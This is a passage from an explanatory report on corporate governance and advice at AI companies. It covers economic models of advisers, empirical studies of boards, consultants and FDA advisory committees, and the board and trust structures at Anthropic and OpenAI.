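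By contrast, in Pei's (2015) model in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, which starts from Crawford and Sobel's, an adviser who has to pay for information reports everything she learns, because she never pays to learn something she would hide. Asking such an adviser to disclose all her findings would achieve little. The company would have to specify in advance what she should investigate.

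Che and Kartik also examined what happens if the leader lets the adviser decide. In an earlier model, the economists Aghion and Tirole had suggested that authority makes people work harder to become informed, because nobody can overrule them. Che and Kartik found an opposite effect, which they call complacency. An adviser who can impose her own view has less reason to gather evidence, because she no longer needs to persuade anyone. In their model, complacency outweighs the extra motivation. Aghion and Tirole had assumed that everybody agrees on what to do when there is no evidence. That assumption is a poor fit for the release of an AI model, where the chief executive may want to launch by default and the adviser may want to wait.

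### Different opinions and different interests

A chief executive might choose between two advisers. One, a former hospital manager, shares the chief executive's aims but thinks hospitals are slower to repair their systems. The other, a representative of a hospital association, agrees with the chief executive about the facts but wants five extra days because the association does not bear the cost of lost sales. If both found the same survey, and the chief executive thought them equally likely to have found it, they would hide the same results, because each would want five more days than the chief executive after seeing it.

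Before the search begins, the manager expects evidence to bring the chief executive closer to her view. The representative expects to remain five days apart from the chief executive whatever she finds, so she can't expect a search to help her persuade. She may still search to avoid suspicion, but Che and Kartik show that this does not make a small difference of interest reliably worth having. In their numerical example, the leader does worse as the adviser's interests begin to diverge from the leader's, and does better than with a like-minded adviser only when they diverge a lot.

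An adviser's opinions and interests can also combine. She works hardest when she expects the evidence to favour her side, and may barely try when she expects it to go against her. If her opinions and interests push her in opposite directions, they can cancel out. An adviser who thinks a model is more dangerous than the chief executive does, but owns shares that would gain from an early launch, might want the same delay as the chief executive and so have no reason to hide anything. No company could measure her fears and finances well enough to arrange this deliberately.

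It may help to ask candidates what finding would make them agree with the company. The manager should be able to name one, but the representative may not be able to. That need not count against her character, since an "interest" in these models can be a sincere belief that patients' safety should matter more than sales.

### Chief executives who fear their own boards

Advice also depends on what the adviser is told, and directors usually get most of their information from the chief executive they are supposed to supervise. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. For example, a chief executive who reports that a safety test went badly can get better advice, but the board can also use that information to monitor more closely and interfere. Because an independent board is a tougher monitor, the chief executive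 may tell it less. Shareholders can therefore be better off with a board that is friendly to management.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) adds dismissal, pay and AI to this trade-off. In the paper's model, the chief executive can solve about half of the problems that come up and can ask the board for help with the rest. But asking suggests weak ability and makes dismissal more likely. To encourage asking, shareholders choose a board that will sometimes keep the chief executive even when a better replacement is available.

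An AI system gives the chief executive another source of advice, one that is private and almost free. In the model, a system able to solve the easiest 60% of all problems could solve 36% of the problems the chief executive can't, which are harder than average. The chief executive then consults the board less, and shareholders respond by making the board even friendlier. Directors' own use of AI weakens this effect, but reverses it only if AI helps them considerably more than it helps the chief executive. Ferreira and Li cite a large survey in which AI use by top executives rose by more than 50% in 2025. They also cite experiments in which people with access to AI advice largely stopped saying "I don't know", answered more questions and got a smaller share of them right.

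The argument depends on the chief executive controlling what directors learn. If staff or outside testers can report to the board directly, keeping quiet protects the chief executive much less. "Better off" also refers to shareholders, and someone who joined a board to protect the public might accept worse advice in return for closer supervision. The argument therefore doesn't show that AI companies should fill their boards with friends of the chief executive.

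*Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius and Meng, 2010) shows that powerful chief executives who nominate directors themselves may prefer more monitoring than shareholders do. They may also protect their position by choosing complex projects that only they understand well, and shareholders may respond by committing to a board made up mostly of advisers. Projects this complex are easy to find at a company that trains frontier models.

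### Terms of appointment

A chief executive who picks an adviser for agreeing with them will probably get candid reports but little investigation. The board could instead choose someone with a different opinion and check separately for conflicting interests. But the chief executive may see the board's adviser as a monitor and share less information.

Prendergast's model suggests that the power to stop the payments matters more than who makes them. A fixed fee and a single, non-renewable term would remove most of the reason to please the chief executive. They would also remove a reason to work, though the adviser in Che and Kartik's model gets no bonus and works because she cares about the decision. If the company wants to reward accuracy, it could score an adviser's forecasts against later events, at least on questions that will be settled within a year or two.

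The briefing can reveal the answer the company hopes to hear, so the adviser could write down her estimate before learning the chief executive's. The chief executive could then see her estimate before settling on a number, as See and colleagues suggest. The adviser still needs the underlying test results, because if she has seen only a slide deck, she can honestly endorse a plan that the missing results would have made her oppose.

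Giving an adviser shares brings her interests closer to the chief executive's, which in Crawford and Sobel's model lets her speak more precisely. It also moves her interests further from those of the hospitals. A company that only wants a better forecast might reasonably offer shares, but one that wants someone to speak for the hospitals should not.

Confidentiality has a similar drawback. A chief executive will share more with an adviser who cannot repeat it, which eases the problem Adams and Ferreira describe. But a broad confidentiality agreement can also stop the adviser from telling anyone that the company ignored her. A narrower agreement could protect technical details and business plans while leaving her free to say that she disagreed and, in general terms, why.

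### How well the models hold up

When people play Crawford and Sobel's game in a laboratory, the adviser conveys less as the bias grows, as the model predicts, but usually tells more of the truth than the model allows. One likely reason is that many people dislike lying even when nobody can catch them, which the basic model leaves out.

Reputation is missing too, because the adviser speaks only once. A real adviser who exaggerates this year may be ignored next year. But reputation can also keep an honest person quiet. Because people remember false alarms, someone who thinks a disaster is 30% likely might reasonably worry about the 70% chance of looking foolish.

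An adviser who disagrees strongly can also resign in public, as some have done. Resigning is more convincing than another memo because she gives up her position, and the chief executive may listen to her more carefully while she stays, knowing that she could resign. But once she resigns, she can no longer advise the company. The chief executive may also stop telling her about plans she would seriously disagree with if they expect her to resign over any serious disagreement.

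A larger group of advisers is not necessarily more candid than a single adviser. Wolitzky describes a case where two advisers both tell the truth because the leader will do something they both hate if their reports differ, but few chief executives could make that threat believable. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that having more advisers makes each reveal more in some settings and less in others, and can leave the leader worse off.

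The evidence on boards comes from ordinary companies. Ferreira and Li cite eight studies, published between 2008 and 2024, as evidence that advising is an important part of a board's role and sometimes conflicts with monitoring. Directors who see themselves mainly as monitors report participating less in boardroom discussions than directors whom the chief executive often asks for advice. Adams and Ferreira's model would predict this, but the explanation could also be simpler: chief executives may ask for advice from the directors they get on with.

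A deeper limitation is that, in these models, the value of advice depends on how well it serves the leader or the company. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the chief executive has to correct for the adviser's extra ten days as a bias. But those ten days may be exactly what the hospitals would ask for if they had a say, and the adviser's candour alone would not get them the extra time. The adviser would also need a vote, or some other way to make the chief executive worse off for refusing.

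## What happens when other organisations bring in outsiders?

A chief executive who can choose whom to ask may never meet the hospital adviser. Laboratory experiments leave out this choice, but field studies cover both leaders who pick their own advisers and leaders who must accept outsiders they didn't pick, such as directors required by law. Organisations that bring in outsiders differ from those that don't, so any difference in their results may have another cause. Only a few researchers have avoided this problem, by using a lottery or a sudden change in the law.

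### Whom chief executives call

The closest match to an AI company's situation is a survey of business leaders, some of them under pressure. For *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends* (2003), McDonald and Westphal sent questionnaires in January 1999 to the chief executives of 600 companies, drawn at random from a Forbes index of the largest firms, and received 241 usable replies. Each chief executive named the senior managers at other companies whom they had asked for advice on strategy in the past year, and said whether each was a friend or an acquaintance. The researchers then checked with the managers named, and the 605 who replied largely confirmed the chief executives' accounts.

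On average, these chief executives had sought such advice nine times in the year. Friends gave 74% of it, and people in the same industry, including some of those friends, gave 75%. In 59% of cases, the adviser had the same kind of career background as the chief executive, such as marketing or engineering.

Chief executives whose companies were doing badly relied on this circle even more. McDonald and Westphal measured performance by a company's stock market value relative to its book value, compared with others in its industry. Their estimates imply that the head of a company one standard deviation below average consulted friends about 11% more often and other people about 10% less often. Such leaders also sought about 31% more advice from inside their own industry and about 19% less from outside it. The total amount of advice they sought did not change consistently, so they were still asking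 for help, but from a narrower group.

Over the next two years, companies whose leaders relied more on friends for advice changed their strategy less. The correlation between advice from friends and later change was −0.27 for the company's range of products and −0.20 for its spread across countries. For advice from people who were not friends, the correlations were positive, at 0.18 and 0.22. These relationships are modest, since a correlation of −0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation between companies. Among struggling companies, more advice from friends was also associated with worse performance three or four years later.

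These findings are all correlations. McDonald and Westphal adjusted for the chief executives' earlier habits, as the executives remembered them. They also repeated part of the analysis on a later survey of 123 companies and again found five of the six relationships between poor performance and choice of adviser. This makes it unlikely that the choice of advisers caused the original poor performance. It is harder to rule out that some chief executives had already decided to keep their strategy and called friends for comfort, in which case the friends had no effect on the decision.

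A leader of an AI company whose latest model has disappointed customers may react in the same way, turning to other founders and investors when an unfamiliar view would be most useful. But even the least familiar advisers in this study were senior managers at other companies, so it can't show what would happen if chief executives consulted nurses or translators. Consulting people inside the company may not help either. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Confirming behaviour* (2020), a comprehensive study of advice to chief executives found that those in financial trouble consult internal advisers who are less likely to offer fresh insight.

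McDonald, Khanna and Westphal (2008), in *Getting Them To Think Outside The Circle*, examined whether share ownership, performance-based pay and board monitoring, the usual ways of aligning executives with shareholders' interests, also affect whom executives consult. Chief executives subject to these measures were more likely to seek advice from people whose views on strategy differed from their own, and this advice was associated with better company performance.

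That is encouraging, but the 2003 survey suggests the opposite about boards. Chief executives consulted friends about 39% more often if somebody else chaired the board, an arrangement meant to make the board more independent. They also consulted friends more if fewer of the outside directors had been appointed since they took office. Perhaps leaders who can't confide in a tough board take their doubts to friends instead, which would fit Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards. McDonald and Westphal included these measures only to adjust their main results, so these findings are weaker evidence than the 2008 study, which was designed to test the question.

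Financial incentives would also broaden a leader's perspective only in some directions. A large shareholding gives an executive good reason to hear about a threat to sales, but not to hear from a hospital that will never be a customer.

### Directors the chief executive did not choose

A chief executive may be able to influence who becomes a director. *External Networking*, a study of directors' social ties, found that companies with more powerful chief executives were more likely to add directors who already had ties to the chief executive. A director can count as independent despite being an old friend of the chief executive.

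Research on whether independent directors improve a company's results has been inconclusive. In 1998, Dalton and colleagues pooled 54 studies of board composition and found little evidence of a relationship between the share of outside directors and financial performance. In 2000, Rhoades, Rechner and Sundaramurthy pooled 37 studies and found a small positive relationship. Both findings are correlations, and they probably make independent boards look worse than they are, because companies in trouble often add independent directors to reassure investors. Profit is also a poor measure of whether directors broadened anyone's perspective. For example, if a board delayed a model for three months to protect hospitals, the delay would appear in these studies only as lost sales.

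Norway provides a better test because the law forced listed companies to fill at least 40% of board seats with women. Thorburn, Eckbo and Nygaard report in *Does gender-balancing the board reduce firm value?* that women's average share of seats rose from 5% in 2001 to 40% by 2008.

In *The Changing of the Boards* (2012), Ahern and Dittmar concluded that the quota lowered companies' value. Companies with no women directors had the most seats to change, and their share prices fell by about 3.5% when the government announced the law. Share prices hardly moved at companies with at least one woman director. In later years, each ten-percentage-point increase in the proportion of women directors that the quota forced on a company reduced its market value relative to its assets by about 12%. Ahern and Dittmar attributed the loss to younger and less experienced directors.

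Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2022), in *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited*, raised three objections. First, it is hard to tell which day investors learned about the quota. Second, share prices tend to move together, so a fall across the Oslo exchange on one day can be mistaken for many separate reactions to the law. Third, the financial crisis began just as companies were completing their new boards, and it may have hit some kinds of company harder for reasons unrelated to women directors. After allowing for these problems, they could not distinguish the quota's effect from zero.

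Eckbo and his colleagues make the stronger case. Companies could have escaped the quota fairly easily by changing their legal form, and owners who expected to lose 12% of their company's value for every ten points would surely have tried. Yet the researchers found that the quota did not cause companies to do so. They explain their results by saying that Norway had plenty of qualified women. Failing to find an effect doesn't prove there was none, but the evidence gives companies little reason to fear that recruiting from outside the usual circle will ruin them.

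Share prices can't show whether the new directors changed any decisions. Matsa and Miller (2013) compared Norwegian companies under the gender quota with other Nordic companies. The Norwegian companies cut fewer jobs, which raised their labour costs and lowered short-term profits, and the difference was largest where the board had previously had no women. This is rare evidence that outsiders changed an identifiable decision, though it would be misleading if the 2008 financial crisis affected Norwegian companies differently from their neighbours. The new directors could also vote, so the study is weaker evidence about advisers who can only talk.

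Employee directors are closer to what the translator might want, because people affected by the company's decisions elect them. German stock corporations traditionally had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. In August 1994, Germany abolished this rule for newly founded companies with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for older ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared companies founded before and after the change. The founding date determined which rule applied, so the comparison comes close to an experiment.

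Employee directors had no detectable effect on wages or on the share of income that went to workers, even though employees had an obvious interest in pay. Companies with employee directors invested more, if anything, contrary to a common fear that owners would hold back money. German unions often negotiate pay for a whole industry, which leaves individual boards less to decide, but the result held even at companies with particularly flexible wages. With a third of the seats, employee directors can make sure the other directors hear their case, but they lose any vote in which the shareholders' representatives vote together. They may have won concessions on matters other than pay.

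### Consultants

Chief executives reported spending more of their working time with consultants than with almost any other group of outsiders, according to a study cited in *What Does Consulting Do?* (Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025). The best evidence that this can be worthwhile comes from an experiment by Bloom and colleagues (2013) with 17 large textile firms near Mumbai, India. The researchers randomly chose which plants would receive about five months of free help from an international consultancy. The comparison plants received only a one-month diagnosis of their problems.

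The consultants taught routine practices, such as recording defects, maintaining looms before they broke and keeping track of stock. Productivity at the advised plants rose by 17% in the first year relative to the comparison plants. Because a lottery decided who got the advice, the advice very likely caused the improvement, though the study covered only 17 firms. Many owners had not known about these practices or had not believed they would be profitable, so the consultants seem to have changed what the owners believed as well as what they did. Nine years later, the advised plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still better managed than the comparison plants.

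According to Innovation Growth Lab, a larger randomised trial of 432 small and medium-sized businesses in Mexico also had good results. Those offered consulting had higher productivity and a better return on assets after a year, and they employed more people several years later. No single management practice explained the gains.

Advice probably worked well in these trials partly because its results were easy to check. A factory owner can try a new maintenance routine, count the broken looms, and keep the extra profit if it works. An AI executive who delays a model to protect hospitals bears the cost and may never learn whether the delay prevented an attack.

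Bijnens and colleagues studied companies more like the usual clients of large consultancies. They used Belgian tax records from 2002 to 2023, which show what every company paid to ten leading strategy consultancies, and found 313 companies that had suddenly started spending heavily on them. A typical engagement lasted no more than a year, and spending averaged about €600,000 in the first year, or 3% of the wage bill. The main analysis covers 296 of these companies and compares each group of clients with a mixture of companies that never hired the consultancies, weighted to match the path the clients had followed before hiring them.

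Over the five years after the consultants started work, the value produced per worker was 3.6% higher at client firms than in the comparison group. Allowing for the margin of error, the difference could be anywhere from just above zero to about 7%. Average wages were 2.7% higher, and workers' share of income did not fall, which counts against the suspicion that consultants mostly move money from staff to shareholders. Dismissals rose slightly, and profitability did not clearly change.

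These companies chose to hire consultants, so the figures partly reflect which companies do so and when. For example, a new chief executive might bring in a consultancy and reorganise the company in the same year, and the reorganisation could have worked just as well without the consultants. Comparing companies that had followed similar trends doesn't solve this, because the new chief executive's plans would not yet show up in the accounts. Bijnens and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

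The gain in Belgium was much smaller than in India, possibly because Belgian clients were already well managed. Within Belgium, the less productive clients also seemed to gain more. A well-run AI company might therefore learn little from a general management consultant and more from someone who knows how hospitals buy software.

The main objection to consultants is that managers hire them to justify decisions they have already made. Bijnens and colleagues asked 70 academics and 37 current or former consultants whether consultants mainly help managers push through difficult choices they wanted to make anyway, by reducing resistance and lending outside approval. Among the academics, 64% agreed, as did 52% of the consultants, who had little reason to admit it. One of the consultants wrote that firms use consultants to reach conclusions faster and "sell them more convincingly to stakeholders".

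The productivity figures can't show whether consultants broadened leaders' perspectives. Productivity might also rise if a manager had already chosen a sensible reorganisation and wanted a consultant's report to get it past the board. The consultant may well have changed the company's decision, because the board would otherwise have blocked the plan, but the manager's own perspective would be no broader than before. Similarly, an AI executive who had already picked a launch date could commission a report on hospital security to justify that decision.

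Another consultant gave Bijnens and colleagues a more favourable account, in which the recommendations often come from the client's own staff and the consultant presents them coherently to the people who decide. A safety researcher whose memo never got past a deputy might welcome that. But it would broaden the chief executive's view only as far as the staff's, and Anthropic's staff expect much faster progress than the public does.

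There is little public record of frontier AI developers hiring consultants to advise their leaders. This is almost no guide to how often they do it, because consultancies don't usually disclose their clients and clients rarely announce the work. The partnerships that both sides publicise have a different purpose. In 2023, for example, Bain announced an alliance with OpenAI, and Boston Consulting Group announced one with Anthropic, to help the consultancies' clients use the developers' models. A consultancy that earns money this way has a reason not to upset its partner, so a developer that wants blunt criticism might do better to hire someone else.

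### The FDA's advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, gets much of its outside advice in public. It can call a meeting of an advisory committee, made up mostly of independent medical and scientific experts, with some members who represent patients, consumers or industry. The committee discusses the evidence and usually votes. The FDA can ignore the vote, so the committee has about as much formal power as an AI company's advisory council. But anyone can compare the vote with the agency's decision.

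*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers all 409 meetings of the agency's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. At 219 of them, members voted on whether to approve a new drug. Four of those votes were tied, and the table shows what happened after the others.

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA approved it within a year | FDA approved it by November 2022 |
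|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The last column leaves out eight votes that the committees later replaced with new ones. In the first year, the FDA followed 85% of positive votes and 88% of negative votes. By November 2022, it had followed 97% of positive votes and 67% of negative votes. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median time to approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative vote.

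The votes and the FDA's decisions are clearly connected, since they agreed 86% of the time. If the agency had approved the same number of drugs within a year but ignored the votes, they would have agreed about 55% of the time, because most votes were positive and the FDA approves most drugs.

That does not prove that the votes influenced the decisions. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations. The committees may often persuade the FDA, they may correctly predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may arrange a committee in a way that favours the decision it wants. The committee and the agency also look at the same trials, so if a drug plainly works, both will probably say yes, even if neither listens to the other.

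Disagreements are more informative, though they too need careful reading. In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA went against the committee in 22% of cases and was usually stricter. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, adds in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* that 62 decisions were stricter than the committee had advised. Of these, 48 concerned new products, and the FDA later approved 29 of them, so many of its refusals were delays. Daval and colleagues followed drugs for longer and found that most disagreements over new drugs eventually ended in approval against the committee's advice.

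By then, the evidence had sometimes changed. One committee advised waiting for trial results before approving the cancer drug pembrolizumab for a type of breast cancer, and the FDA approved that use only after the results came in. The agency seems to have taken the advice, although it might have waited anyway. Other committees advised waiting for results on two more cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both without waiting. It also approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a nearly unanimous vote against it. In these three cases the agency clearly heard the advice, which it had requested in public, but decided against it.

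The FDA also chooses when to consult its committees. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but 18 times in each of 2020 and 2021. Cost and the pandemic may explain part of the fall, but an agency can also keep its agreement rate high by not asking a committee it expects to say no. For example, the FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of Pfizer's Covid vaccine for the general population, and the agency authorised it a few months later without calling the committee back. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, interprets this pattern as a way to gain public legitimacy from committees while avoiding scrutiny of controversial reversals, which is much the same suspicion people have about consultants.

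*Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that half of the voting members at 88 meetings were temporary. The FDA's later action matched the temporary members' majority view in 87.5% of cases and the permanent members' in 80.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So there is no good evidence from those years that the agency used temporary seats to get the answers it wanted.

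The FDA's July 2026 panel meeting on peptides is harder to defend. It covered a group of peptides, short chains of amino acids, that people inject in the hope of healing faster or losing weight. The FDA had restricted several of them three years earlier over safety concerns, but the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wanted people to have easier access. Earlier panels on peptides had consisted of academics and researchers. Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* that the new panel consisted mainly of health professionals who prescribe, produce or promote them. FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest before the meeting, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

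Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that, on the first day, narrow majorities of the FDA panel recommended letting specialised pharmacies make four of the peptides despite a lack of rigorous testing. The panel went against the advice of FDA staff, which Semuels (2026) called highly unusual in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*. By the end of the meeting, the panel had backed six peptides, but the vote is not binding (ABC News, *FDA advisers narrowly vote to add 6 peptides to a drug compounding*, 2026). The FDA (2026) described its committees as independent bodies when it began a nationwide search for new members in September.

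If the FDA adds the six peptides to its list, the decision may not be evidence of its advisers' influence. The health secretary had made his view known before the panel met, and his department oversees the FDA, which chose the panel's members. A count of votes and decisions would still include six more cases of agreement. The case would also seem to meet the stricter test of influence, because the staff's opposition was on record before the vote and the agency would have moved in the direction its advisers urged.

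## Can the boards of AI companies change what their leaders decide?

Directors have a vote, unlike the hospital adviser and the FDA's committees. Whether they use it against a chief executive depends partly on who appoints them and how much they hear before a decision. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to give some power over directors to people without a financial stake in the company. OpenAI is the only frontier developer whose board has dismissed its chief executive, who returned within a week.

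### Anthropic's directors and trustees

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the price on November 18, and trading began the next day. Before such a sale, American law requires a company to publish a prospectus that describes who controls the company. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and revised it several times. The main terms on control are the same in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before pricing, and in the final version, as described by Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

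The Trust elects four of the board's seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. In late October the board had six members, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Three of them are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, who chairs the board, and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The other three are Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The pseudonymous writer loops worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan hold Trust seats. The fourth Trust seat had been empty since a director resigned in May.

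Almost everyone on this board has run or financed large companies. Narasimhan is probably the most likely to ask about the hospital with old software, since he has worked in medicine for more than twenty years and sells products that a regulator has to approve first. Neither workers nor the public elected any of the directors, and few, if any, of them have spent a career on problems like the translator's.

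The trustees' backgrounds are more varied. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank and once advised Senator John McCain, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, during the 2008 financial crisis. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October. One of the five seats was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. Zinner explains that the trustees choose new members by majority vote and serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals.

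Bernanke's appointment on July 9, 2026, is the clearest example of the Trust seeking a perspective that Anthropic's leaders lacked. Few people know more about how economies behave in a crisis, and Daniela Amodei said his judgment would make the company better at anticipating how AI affects workforces and economies (Anthropic, 2026). But trustees give their advice in private, so outsiders can't tell whether he has changed anyone's mind.

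The Trust has less expertise in AI safety than it began with. The first five trustees, whom Anthropic listed in 2023, included Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend. Only Shah remains from that group. The prospectus still puts AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance in general. This loss of expertise matters if the main aim is for outsiders to notice that a model is dangerous. It matters less for the wider aim of bringing in other views, because Anthropic already has many safety researchers but no central banker outside the Trust.

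### From trustee to employee

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was a trustee until August 2026, when he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* that he took the job while the company was dealing with a Pentagon blacklist and disputes over export controls. When he joined the Trust, Anthropic quoted Shah's praise for his background in law, governance and international affairs. That background makes the company's decision to hire him easy to understand.

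The move still weakens the claim that trustees are independent, because future trustees now know that such a move is possible. A trustee owns no shares in Anthropic, but one who hopes for a senior job there has a financial reason to stay on good terms with its leaders. Prendergast's model of yes men describes the same problem, with a bonus instead of a job offer. There is no evidence that Cuéllar was lenient toward the company while he was a trustee, and he gave up his vote when he left.

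His departure also left the Trust short of trustees. According to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026), Stubbs filled one of two open seats, the other being Cuéllar's. So three people held all the Trust's powers for part of the autumn, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

### What the Trust can do about a release

The Trust can stop company decisions only indirectly. Its trustees can choose and remove directors and give advice. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus explicitly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust simply as able to stop company decisions.

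Suppose the trustees agree with the hospital adviser that the company should wait three months to release the model that finds security flaws. They can tell Dario Amodei, but he can disagree. They could then replace some of the directors they had elected, and the new directors could vote to delay the release or even to replace him. This would be slow, and the trustees would first have to know about the release. The company must warn the Trust before certain actions, and loops gives as examples transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The company may not have to warn the Trust about an ordinary product launch.

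Anthropic explained in 2023 why it designed the Trust this way. It said that AI could harm people who never deal with the company and so cannot bargain with it, and that ordinary company law gives directors little reason to care about them. Anthropic meant the Trust to correct this for extreme events, such as when the company must choose between checking a model for catastrophic risks and being first to market. It did not expect trustees to intervene in everyday decisions, and it expected directors to make the important decisions knowing that most of them answered to the Trust.

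The prospectus also does not make clear that the board decides on releases at all. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, quotes Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, who had not seen any explicit requirement that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, takes a more favourable view, that the filing shows who can pause a release, but advises investors to test whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. Frazier's point is more worrying. Directors who can dismiss a chief executive can always demand a say, but if no rule requires management to bring releases to them, they have to know when to ask.

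### The founders, the employees and who can override the Trust

In practice, Anthropic's founders choose the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no right to profits. Public shareholders divide the other 49.9%. According to the prospectus, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

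The founders own much less of the company than they control. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million ordinary shares and that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of Anthropic, so the seven together own roughly a tenth. Issuing new shares does not dilute their 50.1%. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the special share follows the public's votes. The special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so two people could still decide every general vote when three founders are left. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), citing Reuters, reports Anthropic's reason for the arrangement, which is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

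This protects the founders from impatient investors, but also from any shareholder who thinks the company is being reckless. Zinner reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4%, but that their shares carry no general vote. Suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their money and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Those contracts could also give suppliers influence, though Zinner found no sign that any supplier had used them that way.

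The Trust has four seats, but shareholders may be able to change or end it. In the original design, a large enough majority of them could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who helped create it, explains that the required majority grows over time. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could still end the Trust. When loops read the company's charter in October, it contained no such power, so the rule had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

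The share offering added another check. One of the four Trust directors is "designated". If the Trust wants to appoint that director, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote. Employees other than the founders hold a special class of shares for a few such votes.

The designated director holds one of seven seats but could have the deciding vote in a serious dispute, because the Trust can fill three seats without anyone's approval and the founders can fill three. If the Trust and the founders disagreed, and the committee sided with the founders, Anthropic's staff would choose that director. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which was created to represent people outside the company. The employees expect much faster progress than the public does, and many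 of them own shares. But they might also be braver than the trustees, since some know the models' faults first-hand.

The empty seat matters for the same reason. The Trust announced Narasimhan's appointment on April 14, 2026, and the other director resigned in May, so its appointees seem to have held four seats for only a few weeks. After the resignation, they held three of the six filled seats. Under the charter in force before the offering, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the three Trust directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had not, he could have decided the matter. As loops put it, the Trust "should really get on filling that vacant seat".

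Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets directors choose a costly delay but does not require them to. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors had a duty to accept Elon Musk's offer in 2022 because the price was so high, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit charter, he says, is meant to avoid that situation. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit is expensive.

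### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI has a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a commercial company, OpenAI Group, which builds and sells the models. The Foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. This power looks stronger than the Trust's, because no group of founders or employees controls any of the seats.

But the two boards have mostly the same members. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, every Foundation director except one also sat on the commercial board. They included Sam Altman, the chief executive; Bret Taylor, a software executive who still chairs both boards; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora; Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a cancer doctor who once ran the Gates Foundation; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency. These directors have to supervise themselves. Ellen Aprill,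 a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said that with so many directors on both boards "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

The exception was Zico Kolter, who leads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined him on the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. The Foundation announced that Christiano would also be a member of the committee and a non-voting observer on the commercial board, so he can take part in the commercial directors' discussions but cannot vote. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the announcement is the better source because the Foundation made the appointment.

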